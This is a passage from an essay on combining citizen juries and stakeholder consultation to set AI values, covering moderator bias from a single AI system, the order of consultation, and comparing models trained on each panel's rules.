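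Using one AI system to moderate every group also changes how bias adds up. Suppose 32 groups each have a human moderator, whose leaning typically shifts the group's support for a proposal by ten points in one direction or the other. If those leanings are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the typical error in the overall result is about 1.8 points (10 divided by the square root of 32). If the AI system shifts support by ten points in every group, the overall result is off by the full ten, however many groups there are.

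An organiser could check for this by randomly assigning groups to different AI systems, with human moderators for some of them. Access to the chatbot should also be random, since people who choose to use one may already like AI. A company's own model shouldn't brief a panel on that company's rules.

### Combining the two

The main reason to use citizen panels to advise on AI values is that much of the disagreement is about what matters. Jurors in Manchester and Coventry didn't need to know how a neural network works to say what a rejected applicant deserves to be told, and they had no commercial interest in a product. Pop Stefanija and Heyman see citizens' juries as a way for non-experts to work through the value trade-offs in a system's design, instead of leaving experts to set the principles.

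Stakeholders are more useful for finding out what a rule would do in practice. Participants who look at one chatbot answer at a time have little reason to think about the effect of a million similar answers during an election, but an organisation that monitors elections would probably raise it at once. Companies can say what they are able to build and commit to building it. Critics with the same access can check whether the companies' claims are convenient excuses.

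The ICO consulted citizens first and practitioners second. It then published draft guidance in December 2019 and gave everyone until 24 January to comment (ICO, 2020). This order prevented the industry from narrowing the citizens' options at the start, but it also let practitioners criticise the jurors' conclusions when the jurors were no longer there to reply. The objection about wrong diagnoses was a good one, and the 36 jurors, who had spent five days on the subject, could have said whether it changed their minds.

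Canadian governments usually let stakeholders set the agenda before citizens respond. For AI, this order would bring in technical knowledge early but also let companies leave out options they dislike. In a safer sequence, companies and their critics would each write part of the briefing. Citizens would then settle the trade-offs, engineers and affected groups would turn the conclusions into rules, and the same citizens would check that the rules matched what they had meant.

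Stakeholders sometimes support giving citizens a role. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day stakeholder assembly of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. The assembly recommended that the British government set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. A permanent body could return to a question when the technology changes, though its members would need replacing periodically, as NICE's were.

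AI companies could compare citizen and stakeholder panels more directly than most governments can, since a government can't easily run the same city under two sets of rules. A company can train one model on each panel's rules, much as Anthropic did with its public and in-house constitutions. People from several countries could then judge the two models' answers without knowing which was which.
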